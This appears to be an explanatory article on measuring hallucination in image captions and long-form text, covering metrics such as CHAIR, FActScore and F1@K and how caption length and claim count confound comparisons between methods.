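Training can unintentionally make captions shorter. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to give the preferred one and less likely to give the rejected one. They wanted the preferred descriptions to contain fewer false objects.

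Each pair consisted of two descriptions of an image by the same model, one written with a hint about which objects were present or absent and one without. A description written with a correct hint was the preferred response in its pair, and one written with a misleading hint was the rejected response. This difference in prompts affected length as well as accuracy. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185.

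A model trained only on these description pairs wrote captions more than 70% shorter than before. If the original captions were about as long as the rejected examples, the new ones were under 56 tokens, which is shorter than the preferred examples. Training would then have exaggerated the length difference between the preferred and rejected examples, because the model learned that shorter was better but not how short a caption should be.

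Khayatan and colleagues give no CHAIR or recall scores for this model, so the effect on its hallucination score is unknown. In their example, the model's caption contained no false objects but was much shorter than the original. They point out that a caption can have a low hallucination score and still be incomplete.

Two methods were tried for removing the length difference between preferred and rejected descriptions. The first adds a correct hint to one prompt and a misleading hint to the other. Preferred descriptions then averaged 106 tokens and rejected ones 103. The second takes a complete description, replaces one sentence with the start of a false statement, such as "The image shows" followed by an absent object, and lets the model continue from there. Later sentences are more likely to be replaced. With this method, the averages were 173 tokens for preferred descriptions and 172 for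 rejected ones. In the same example, models trained on pairs from either method wrote captions about as long as the original but without its false objects.

The final training set drew its description pairs equally from all three methods and added several types of question about the images. Per-caption CHAIR fell from 37.8% to 23.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 53% to 12% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. F1 rose from 65.5% to 71.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 66.8% to 73.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The higher F1 suggests that shorter captions were not the main cause of the improvement, but the training set included the pairs that taught brevity, and the scores don't show how much those pairs contributed.

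### Comparing methods at equal CHAIR or equal F1

Many methods have a strength setting that moves a model between longer, riskier captions and shorter, safer ones. A comparison is more informative if it holds either length or risk fixed, as with coverage for short answers.

Tu and colleagues did this with their method, AttnReal. It finds words already written in the caption that receive more attention than average, scales that attention down and spreads the difference evenly over the image. At a setting of 0.7, for example, a word with an attention weight of 0.10 keeps 0.07, and the other 0.03 goes to the image. Lower settings have a stronger effect.

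As Tu and colleagues strengthened AttnReal, CHAIR kept falling, but F1 rose and then fell. They explain that precision improves quickly at first, but once few false objects remain, it can improve little further, and the model starts to leave out objects that are in the image but that it is less certain about.

They then chose one setting to match the lowest CHAIR among the competing methods and another to match the highest F1. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B when it always chooses the most likely next token. The last column is recall, estimated from F1 and per-object CHAIR.

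| Method | Per-caption CHAIR | Per-object CHAIR | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 14.3% | 77.1% | 70% |
| PAI | 29.6% | 7.3% | 76.0% | 64% |
| AttnReal, matched to PAI's CHAIR | 30.6% | 7.0% | 78.3% | 68% |
| AttnReal, matched to the best F1 | 23.0% | 5.3% | 77.3% | 65% |

AttnReal had a higher F1 than PAI at nearly the same CHAIR. Since precision was about equal, the difference must come from recall, meaning that AttnReal's captions named more of the objects actually in the images. This is the stronger comparison because shorter captions can't explain the higher F1.

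The improvement is larger at equal F1, where AttnReal halves the unmodified model's per-caption CHAIR, but part of it comes from saying less. Recall falls by about five points, as it must when precision rises and F1 stays the same. A user who cares mostly about errors would still welcome that exchange.

Both comparisons give AttnReal an advantage, because Tu and colleagues adjusted its strength but ran the other methods at their default settings. PAI might do better at another strength. Comparing the full curves for both methods would settle this.

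F1 scores from different papers are not comparable. For unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on samples of 500 COCO images, Jung and colleagues report an F1 of 82.0%, Tu and colleagues 77.1% and Khayatan and colleagues 66.8%. Per-object CHAIR is similar in all three, between 13.9% and 15.3%, so the papers probably differ mainly in how they measure recall. A new method's F1 therefore means little without a baseline from the same paper.

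AttnReal's advantage also depends on the model. With MiniGPT-4, its F1 at matched CHAIR only equalled PAI's, at 70.9%. On AMBER, AttnReal cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR from 6.1% to 3.2% and left recall at about 51%, whereas PAI lowered recall to 47.2%. For MiniGPT-4, AttnReal cut CHAIR on AMBER from 15.1% to 10.3%, but recall fell from 62.6% to 56.7%, compared with a fall to 59.3% with PAI.

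## Precision and recall of claims in long texts

Researchers can check a caption against a list of the objects in the picture, but there is no fixed list of true things that a biography or an essay could mention. FActScore, the most widely used score for long texts, therefore measures only precision.

### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, developed the score on biographies. They gave models the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, for 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and then took four steps:

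1. Set aside replies in which the model declines to answer.
2. Split each remaining biography into claims that each convey one piece of information.
3. Look up each claim in a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia, and label it supported or not.
4. Divide the supported claims by all claims in each biography, then average the results.

Splitting the text into claims matters because sentences often mix truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported claims. The human annotators also marked claims that had nothing to do with the person, which earned no credit but still counted in the total. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

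Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version in which one language model splits the text into claims and another compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. However, FActScores produced with different checking models are not comparable. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) used open models instead and got the same ranking of ten language models, but GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%.

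### Refusals and very short answers

FActScore leaves out refusals, so it works like accuracy on attempted questions, and a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. On a test with equal numbers of people from each extreme, ChatGPT would score 48%. If it declined to write about the obscure half, it would score 80% without getting any more claims right.

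The basic score also ignores length. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a response with a single correct claim would score 100%, more than a long response with one error among many correct claims. To reduce this problem, the official software lowers the score of any response with fewer than 10 claims, or about two sentences, unless the user turns the penalty off, according to PyPI's *FActScore* page. The software also reports the score without the penalty, the share of prompts answered and the average number of claims. It doesn't detect refusals by default, so a user may score them as biographies by mistake.

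A threshold of 10 claims catches only extremely short responses. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both built on the same base model, had nearly equal FActScores of 39.7% and 38.9%. But Alpaca made 17 claims per biography, about 7 supported and 10 unsupported, while Vicuna made 46, about 18 supported and 28 unsupported. Vicuna also declined 9% of the prompts. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

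Even a long, accurate text can leave out the main point. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the succession but never explains how she became queen.

### F1@K and the choice of K

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, an automatic checker that looks up each claim with Google Search. It also proposed a score called F1@K, which requires someone to decide how many supported claims a good answer should contain. That number is K. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the definition. If a response makes T claims and S of them are supported, then

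precision = S/T and recall at K = min(S/K, 1).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K. If output A has 20 supported and 5 unsupported claims, and output B has 10 supported and 1 unsupported, B has higher precision (about 91%, compared with 80% for A) but half as many supported claims.

| Output | Precision | Recall at 64 | F1@64 | Recall at 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 31% | 0.45 | 100% | 0.89 |
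| B | 91% | 16% | 0.27 | 100% | 0.95 |

A scores higher at K = 64 and B scores higher at K = 10, although neither output has changed. For whole-number values of K, B leads up to 11 and A leads from 12 onwards. Choosing K therefore means judging how much detail the reader wants.

It also determines whether a model should add more claims. As long as S is no larger than K, the score simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

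This metric rewards guessing, as the F-score for short answers does. At K = 64, adding a claim to output A would raise its expected score if the claim's chance of being right is above about 22%, half the output's current score. Once a response has K supported claims, recall stays at 100% and only precision matters, so an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the text.

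Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that K was based on the median number of claims made by a collection of models, so it depends on the behaviour the score is meant to measure. If all those models made fewer claims, K would fall too. The same K is also used for every prompt, regardless of how many facts are known about the subject. If only 20 facts are known about a person, a flawless biography containing all of them gets an F1@64 of just 0.48.

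*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) calls a constant like K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. This avoids choosing K, but readers must still decide whether 30 supported claims with 10 errors are better than 20 with 3.

### Why longer answers are less precise

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. They checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if it wasn't supported there, against Google results. This method agreed with human fact-checkers 89% of the time, compared with 70% for FActScore, which often missed true claims that weren't on the person's own page.

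Precision fell from about 94.5% for 100-word biographies to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% near 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. A model can gain several points of precision simply because someone asks it for less text. If the number of claims is proportional to length, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one and nearly nine times as many errors.

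One of the three explanations Zhao and colleagues tested was that early errors cause later ones. A claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was (a correlation of about 0.1), but the correlation disappeared for claims further apart. They also put a false statement in the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after a true first sentence. In the image captions that Peng and colleagues studied, by contrast, avoiding an early mention of an object that wasn't in the image reduced later errors of the same kind. The biography test may be too weak, though. In the published example, the false statement moved Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day, and few later facts depend on that.

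A test with GPT-4o did not support a second possibility, that models become less accurate when they have more preceding text to process. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. Precision in the career section stayed near 92.5% whether the first section had about 100 words or more than 400.

The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it knows well, had the most support. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic from a person's life with 200 words on each of two topics. Across the same pairs of topics, precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the model switched topics. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

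These experiments used only GPT-4o, but the third explanation also fits an earlier finding by Min and colleagues that claims near the end of a biography are less accurate. They suggested that models tend to begin with facts that appear often in their training data, such as nationality and profession.

Short responses can still be imprecise. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports that a version of its training method that always preferred the shortest response produced a model that made very few claims and still had poor precision. A model asked for 100 words can include only the facts it is most likely to get right, but training on short examples may shorten its responses without improving its selection of claims.

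### Padding with safe claims

A model can also raise its precision by adding obvious claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily exceed 80% precision while conveying almost no information.

Suppose a biography makes five specific claims, three of them true. Its precision is 60%. Adding ten obviously true statements, such as "she was a person" and "she had a career", raises it to 13 out of 15, or 87%. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because the padding also counts towards recall. Ten such statements would raise output A's F1@64 from 0.45 to 0.61.

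Core is a filter that works between splitting the text and checking the claims. It removes repetition by never keeping two claims if one implies the other. From "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", it keeps only one. To favour the more informative claim, it gives each a weight of

w = −log p,

where p is the estimated probability that the claim is true, given that some obvious statement about the person is true, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A claim that is almost certain gets a weight near zero, while one with a probability of 10% gets 2.3. Core selects the compatible set with the highest total weight and discards claims that follow from the obvious statements. In the example with ten added statements, an ideal filter would bring precision back to 60%.

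The weights also penalize a model for listing every alternative. "The coin landed heads and tails" splits into two claims, one of which must be true, so ordinary precision is 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is zero.

Core depends on a suitable list of obvious statements and on a model that can detect when one claim implies another. It corrects precision but doesn't identify missing facts. It can also count a specific, true claim about the wrong subject, unless the user adds the optional relevance check.

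### Recall of the facts that matter

Jafari and colleagues replace K with a list of facts for each prompt. Their system retrieves documents, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The system rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and adds them to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the listed facts that appear in the response, divided by the total importance of the whole list.

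Suppose the list for a biography of Marie Curie has three facts: she won two Nobel Prizes (importance 2), she was born in Warsaw (1.25) and she owned a bicycle (0.25). A response that mentions only the prizes and one that mentions only the bicycle both have a plain recall of 33%, but weighted recall is 57% for the first and 7% for the second.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, LongFact and a set of varied writing tasks called LongForm. The table shows the ranges across models, with all facts counted equally.

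| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongFact | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm | 20–33% | 4–9% |

These figures are so low partly because a true claim lowers precision if the retrieved passages don't support it. The biography results therefore aren't comparable with FActScores. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

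Making more claims did not always raise recall by much. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per response and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini made about 38 claims and had almost the same recall, 42.6%, with the highest precision, 38.6%. When Jafari and colleagues weighted facts by importance, they found that models were better at including a few central facts than the full set of relevant ones. This weighting is useful because leaving out minor facts may be good editing. But a language model assigns the weights, and a reader might rank the facts differently.

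*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) both weights points by importance and penalizes errors. Its benchmark, GAMUT, sorts the points an answer should include into three tiers and gives the most weight to those essential to answering the question. A correct point earns full credit, an imprecise one (the right genus but not the species, for example) earns partial credit, a missing one earns nothing, and a contradiction loses credit. A cautious answer therefore scores higher than a confident wrong one, but omitting an essential point still lowers the score more than omitting background.

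### The eligibility rule in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from 2025, tests long answers based on a supplied document. Judge models first decide whether a response adequately does what the user asked, without counting missing facts, and disqualify any response that doesn't, however accurate. If a user asks for a summary of the financial risks in a company report, "The report discusses several risks" might be entirely true and still fail. A response that passes must then be fully grounded in the document to count as a success. The current version, part of the FACTS suite that Cheng and colleagues describe, uses improved judge models.

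The rule stops a model from scoring well with refusals and empty generalities, but among answers that pass it, shorter ones still have an advantage. One ungrounded claim can make the whole response fail, just as one false object counts against a whole caption in per-caption CHAIR.

### Training for detail and relevance

When precision is the training reward, a model may learn to write less. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

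reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first part of the reward is roughly precision, the second favors detail, and the third favors relevance and general quality, as judged by a language model. λ and μ are the weights on the last two parts. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after first teaching it to reason before answering. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

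| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

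Chen and colleagues chose the model trained for precision and relevance as their main result. It made about six fewer claims per response than the original, but 5.5 more supported ones. Deleting claims can't add supported ones, so the higher precision did not come only from making fewer claims.

The precision-only reward didn't make responses less detailed either, despite the concern that motivated the design. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which Chen and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero. A response with one supported claim and no errors scores only 0.5, while one with 30 supported claims and no errors scores 0.97, so this version of precision rewards some detail.

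The model trained for precision and detail shows why counting supported claims isn't enough. It had the highest precision and 63% more supported claims than the original, yet GPT-4o ranked its responses lowest. Chen and colleagues found that the model added general statements barely relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Core's filter for obvious claims might keep many of those facts because they are specific, so a relevance check is needed to remove them.

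Training on preferred and rejected responses had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues paired more and less precise responses of nearly equal length, so that the model wouldn't just learn to be brief. Precision reached 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims per response, but GPT-4o preferred the model's responses only 37.8% of the time. All these claim counts come from automatic checkers. Chen and colleagues used different models to check claims in training and in the final test, but did not have people check the results.

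In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reward the model for including facts from a checklist instead of for detail in general. They build the checklist by sampling eight responses to each question from the original model, keeping the claims that Wikipedia supports, and removing duplicates and minor points. Training also rewards the model for avoiding false claims, both on and off the list.

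With Qwen2.5-14B, a reward for truthfulness alone reduced detail on LongWiki, a set of prompts based on Wikipedia. Precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall at K = 32 fell from 66.1% to 36.9%, or from about 21 supported claims to 12, counting at most 32 per response. The combined reward raised both, precision to 55.2% and recall to 68.1%. On LongFact, it raised precision only slightly, from 68.5% to 70.4%, but increased supported claims from about 39 to 50, counting at most 64 per response.

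Li and colleagues write that rewards based on FActScore consistently sacrifice recall for precision. But in their main results, this trade-off appeared only on LongWiki, while recall rose slightly on LongFact and on Factory, a harder set of prompts. Adding a reward for the number of claims recovered most of the lost detail. For a model already trained on another model's responses, the added reward raised F1@64 on LongFact from 0.504 to 0.685, close to the checklist method's 0.692.

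The checklist contains only facts that appeared in at least one of the original model's eight responses. The method is therefore designed to train a model to include more of the facts it can already produce, not to add new ones. Readers still benefit when an answer includes more true and relevant claims.

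## Controls for length and amount of detail

A method that reduces false claims often shortens the output too, so a fair comparison needs outputs of similar length from both models. Length alone can greatly change a caption score. In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that InstructBLIP, an open model that describes images, named an absent object in 1.4% of its captions of COCO photographs, against 59.1% for another model, Shikra. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged 2.3 words and Shikra's 91.2. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) also reports about ten times as much object hallucination in InstructBLIP's long captions as in its short ones.

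Papers should at least report caption length. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it next to CHAIR, which measures mentions of absent objects. VTI, a method that adjusts the model's internal activity, cut per-caption CHAIR from 53% to 36%, but its captions were 18% shorter and its per-object CHAIR was no better than the unmodified model's. The paper's own method shortened captions by only 9% and improved both scores. Reported lengths can help readers spot suspicious gains, but they don't show how much of a drop in CHAIR came from shorter captions. Measuring that requires a control. The four in use, from weakest to strongest, are a common token limit, comparison within length bins, regression on length, and captions written to the same length or number of claims.

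### A common token limit

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B name fewer absent objects by changing a small part of the model. It has 1,024 attention heads, components that each set how much weight parts of the image and the earlier text receive. They looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped when the model named an absent object. They then disabled heads one at a time, measured how much the probability of those false words changed, and selected the 32 heads with the largest effect.

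They made two changes to these heads. First, they added an adapter, a small set of trainable adjustments. In each training pair, the preferred response was a human-written COCO caption and the rejected one was the model's own caption with a false object. COCO captions are short, so the training also taught the model to write less. Second, they added a controller that makes object words less likely whenever the 32 heads give less than 8% of their attention to the image during writing.

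The table shows the results on 400 new images.

| Method | Per-caption CHAIR | Per-object CHAIR | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Controller only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

With both changes, captions were less than half as long and object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. If each object counts once per caption, the unmodified model named about 78 true and 14 false objects for every 100 in the images, and the changed model named about 70 true and 7 false. As with PAI, the attention-boosting method, the changes removed false objects far more selectively than random deletion would, but ending captions early could explain part of this selectivity.

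The controller alone didn't shorten captions, so its results are the easiest to interpret. It lowered per-caption CHAIR by 6 points, but the drop in per-object CHAIR could have been due to chance. In further tests, it lowered per-caption CHAIR by only about 1 point with shorter captions and about 2 points with longer ones. Most of the headline improvement therefore came from the adapter, which also shortened the captions.

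To check that the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter in the same way on randomly chosen heads in the same layers. On a separate set of 200 images, its per-caption CHAIR was 40.0%, no better than the unmodified model's, while the adapter on the selected heads reached 10.0%. This shows that not every adapter trained on these pairs would have worked, but the improvement could still come from brevity, because the study gives no caption lengths for this test and the selected heads may simply be the ones through which training can shorten captions. The 10.0% is also far below the 26.5% that the same adapter scored in the main test, a gap too large for chance, so the two tests probably differed in more than their images.

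The researchers then gave every method the same token limit.

| Token limit | Unmodified model: words | Per-caption CHAIR | Both changes: words | Per-caption CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 27.9 | 21.5% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 29.6 | 23.0% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 43.7 | 21.5% |

A token limit can shorten long captions but can't lengthen short ones. The 64-token limit cut off many of the unmodified model's captions, while the changed model had usually finished well before that point, so the averages were still 49.5 and 27.9 words, respectively.

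The 64-token limit rules out the explanation that the whole gain came from false objects the unmodified model adds after its first 64 tokens. But the gain at that limit was modest. Per-object CHAIR was 9.1% with both changes, within the 95% interval for the unmodified model (8.6% to 12.7%). The relative reduction in per-caption CHAIR grew from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128. Sandhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmodified model drifts away from the image as it writes more. But the difference in length also grew, from about 22 words to 40.

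The closest comparison to one at equal length is between the unmodified model with a 64-token limit (49.5 words, 28.0%) and the changed model with a 128-token limit (43.7 words, 21.5%). The unmodified model's score rose by about 0.75 points per extra word between the 64- and 80-token limits, so its six extra words could explain about four of the 6.5 points separating the models. The remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance with 400 images.

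When the token limit rises, a model that always picks the most likely next token can only add words to its captions, so the share of captions with a false object can't fall. But the adapter's share fell from 26.5% at 80 tokens to 22.3% at 128, which suggests that something besides the limit changed between the runs. Sandhu and colleagues don't claim that their method improves captions overall, and they call a fully length-matched test with human judges the most important missing control.

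### Length bins

Grouping outputs by length makes it possible to compare captions of similar size. *EVA-Cap* (Shi, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that describes videos together with their sound. Overall, EVA-Cap had a higher hallucination rate than a rival model, DiaDem (17.0% against 15.5%), but missed fewer events (17.6% against 21.1%). In the paper's figures, this hallucination rate rises in proportion to the number of false statements per caption, so writing more tends to raise it.

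| Caption length in tokens | DiaDem | EVA-Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 700 | 18.6% | 17.4% |
| 700 to 999 | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 to 2,048 | 14.9% | 17.0% |

EVA-Cap was better in two of the three groups, and Shi and colleagues conclude that it is more reliable for compact captions but behind on long ones. But the groups probably differed greatly in size. If the overall rate is an average over captions, DiaDem's 15.5% requires about four-fifths of its captions to have been in the longest group, where it did better than EVA-Cap.

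Comparing captions within length bins rules out the possibility that one model looks better only because more of its captions are short. Some difference in length remains within each bin, especially one that runs from 1,000 to 2,048 tokens. Each bin also contains a different set of videos for each model, because a video that gets a short caption from one model may get a long one from the other.

### Regression on length

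Regression replaces the bins with a smooth curve fitted to every output. DatologyAI, which sells data curation (selecting and cleaning training data), used it in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). The company compared models of three sizes trained on its curated data with otherwise identical models trained on the uncurated version. The regression predicts whether an answer is correct from its length, the benchmark, the model's size and whether the training data was curated. The estimated effect of curation is the accuracy gap between a curated and an uncurated model whose answers are equally long.

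Across about a million answers, the curated models' lead in accuracy was 17.6 percentage points after adjusting for answer length (95% interval 13.3 to 21.8). The unadjusted lead was 17.1 points, so the curated models did not score higher just because their answers were shorter. Most of the questions need only a few words to answer, and in that range length had little effect on accuracy.

A regression can account for small differences in length that wide bins miss, and including the benchmark as a factor keeps easy tests from being compared with hard ones. But this regression assumes that length affects both models in the same way, because it uses a single curve for each pair of models and lets them differ only by a constant.

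### Writing to the same length

The strongest control sets the length before the model writes. Zhai and colleagues prompted four models for detailed descriptions of 100 images and kept the averages close to 100 words and 9 objects. InstructBLIP now named an absent object in 72% of its captions and Shikra in 83%, so the earlier forty-fold difference between them almost disappeared. The images and the method of identifying objects had also changed, which may explain part of the rise. The match was also loose, with averages ranging from 92 to 109 words and from 8.0 to 9.3 objects.

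Truncating the longer caption is a weaker substitute, because errors aren't spread evenly. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for finding errors in captions, found that wrong sentences were most common in positions two to four. The first sentence was less likely to be wrong, perhaps because it often summarizes the whole image. Cutting a caption to its first sentence therefore keeps the part least likely to be wrong. A model asked for one sentence can also select what to include. For any method that shortens captions, the simplest baseline is the unmodified model with an instruction to be brief.

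Captions of equal length can differ in how much they describe. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, trained LLaVA-1.6-7B to respond consistently when parts of an image were hidden. On AMBER, the share of named objects that were absent from the image fell from 8.3% to 3.1%, while average length barely changed, from 131 to 125 tokens. Recall rose from 61.0% to 68.1%, so on this test the model described more with fewer errors. On Object HalBench, average length stayed at 164 tokens and hallucination fell again, but the captions named fewer of the objects in the images, with recall falling from 55.0% to 51.1%.

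Matching the number of claims prevents a model from scoring higher just by leaving things out. If two models each name eight objects, the one with higher precision has also named more objects correctly. Matching coverage does the same for short answers. The models could still choose objects of different importance, such as eight pieces of cutlery instead of the people at the table.

### Equal copying in summaries

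Summarization research faced a similar problem earlier. A summary that copies its source word for word is almost certain to be faithful, so a method can seem to improve faithfulness just by copying more. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus et al., 2021) dealt with this by measuring how much faithfulness copying alone can achieve.

The researchers divided the training summaries into four groups, from least to most copied, and trained a separate control model on each. People then judged whether 200 summaries from each model were faithful. On Gigaword, a set of news headlines, faithfulness rose with the amount of copying in the training summaries.

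| Model | Words copied from the source | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Control 2 | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Control 3 | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Control 4 | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Baseline, trained on everything | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| The paper's selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

Loss Truncation, an existing method that drops unusual training examples, was no better than a simple control at the same level of copying. It scored almost 4 points above the baseline, but a straight line between the third and fourth controls gives about 87.8% at that level. The paper's selector generates a summary with each control model and picks the least copied one that it judges faithful. It scored about 2.5 points above the control curve.

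Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from earlier methods came from extra copying. Their Gigaword figures support a narrower claim, that Loss Truncation only caught up with the controls. The baseline was about 4 points below the controls' curve, and moving along that curve from the baseline's level of copying to Loss Truncation's adds less than 1 point, so extra copying doesn't account for all of Loss Truncation's gain.

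The same design would work for captions. A researcher could ask the unmodified model for captions of 20, 40, 60 and 80 words, plot errors against length, and check whether the new method makes fewer errors than the curve predicts for captions of the same length. Sandhu and colleagues' token limits give three points on such a curve, but the shortest is 49.5 words, and the average caption from their full method was always shorter than that.

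### Splitting a change into length and rate

Published averages can show how much of a change came from length even when nobody has run a matched test. Let L be the length of a caption, r the number of false mentions per unit of length and H the number of false mentions per caption, so that H = L × r. If a method changes L₁ and r₁ to L₂ and r₂, then

H₂ − H₁ = L₂r₂ − L₁r₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/2 × (L₂ − L₁) + (L₁ + L₂)/2 × (r₂ − r₁).

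Multiplying out the right-hand side gives L₂r₂ − L₁r₁ again, because the other terms cancel. The first part is the effect of the change in length at the average rate, and the second is the effect of the change in the rate at the average length.

DatologyAI's captions show why it is worth controlling for length. For the 2-billion-parameter pair, curation cut the average caption by 59%, from 2,449 characters to 993, but cut false mentions per caption by only 19%, from 2.45 to 1.98. The rate of false mentions therefore almost doubled, from 1.00 to 1.99 per 1,000 characters. The shorter length accounts for a change of −2.18 false mentions per caption and the higher rate for +1.71, which gives the net change of −0.47.

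The paper's own split, in Appendix A, uses the uncurated model's rate and the curated model's length instead of averages. It gives −1.46 for length and +0.99 for the rate. The paper describes the two models' grounding per character as essentially the same, which contradicts its own figures.

Precision per claim was similar, at 83.3% for the curated model and 81.5% for the uncurated one. Dividing false mentions by the share of claims that were false gives roughly 11.9 and 13.2 checkable claims per caption, respectively. Curation removed more than half the characters but only about a tenth of the claims. When length is measured in claims, both parts of the split are negative, at −0.24 for fewer claims and −0.23 for a lower error rate.

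The paper is wrong about the rate per character, but it also gives the curated model too little credit by attributing the whole improvement to brevity. Claims are a better unit than characters here. The paper notes that Qwen3.5-4B's captions had seven times as many characters as InternVL3.5-4B's, but only 1.35 times as many claims. An independent test would be useful because DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result, and its automated judge compared captions with human descriptions without seeing the images.

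The split also explains why *EVA-Cap* rewards recall but not precision. When Shi and colleagues added a precision reward, captions shrank from 748 tokens to 625 and the hallucination rate fell from 17.7% to 16.2%, but false statements per 1,000 tokens rose from 8.1 to 8.9. The shorter captions account for about 1.05 fewer false statements per caption, and the higher rate per token for about 0.55 more. The model also missed more events, which contributed to the decision.

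### When adjusting for length misleads

The main objection to adjusting for caption length is that the method being tested has changed it. A doctor comparing two drugs can safely adjust for the patients' age, because neither drug affects it. Caption length is more like blood pressure measured after treatment, because changing it may be part of how the treatment works.

Adjusting for length can hide a real benefit. On a separate captioning test, DatologyAI's curated 2B model included 63.0% of the details on a checklist, compared with 62.4% for the uncurated model. A score per character would make the curated model look twice as bad, even though its readers got about the same information in much less text, with fewer false mentions.

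Comparing outputs of equal length can also mean comparing different tasks. Suppose that, for each of two models, 10% of the objects named in captions of simple images are false, and 30% in captions of busy ones. The old model writes 50 words about a simple image and 100 about a busy one, while the new model writes 25 and 50. The old model's 50-word captions therefore all describe simple images, and the new model's all describe busy ones. At equal length, the new model's error rate seems three times as high, although the two models are equally accurate on both kinds of image. Asking both models for 50 words about each image removes this problem, but sorting or adjusting finished captions may not.

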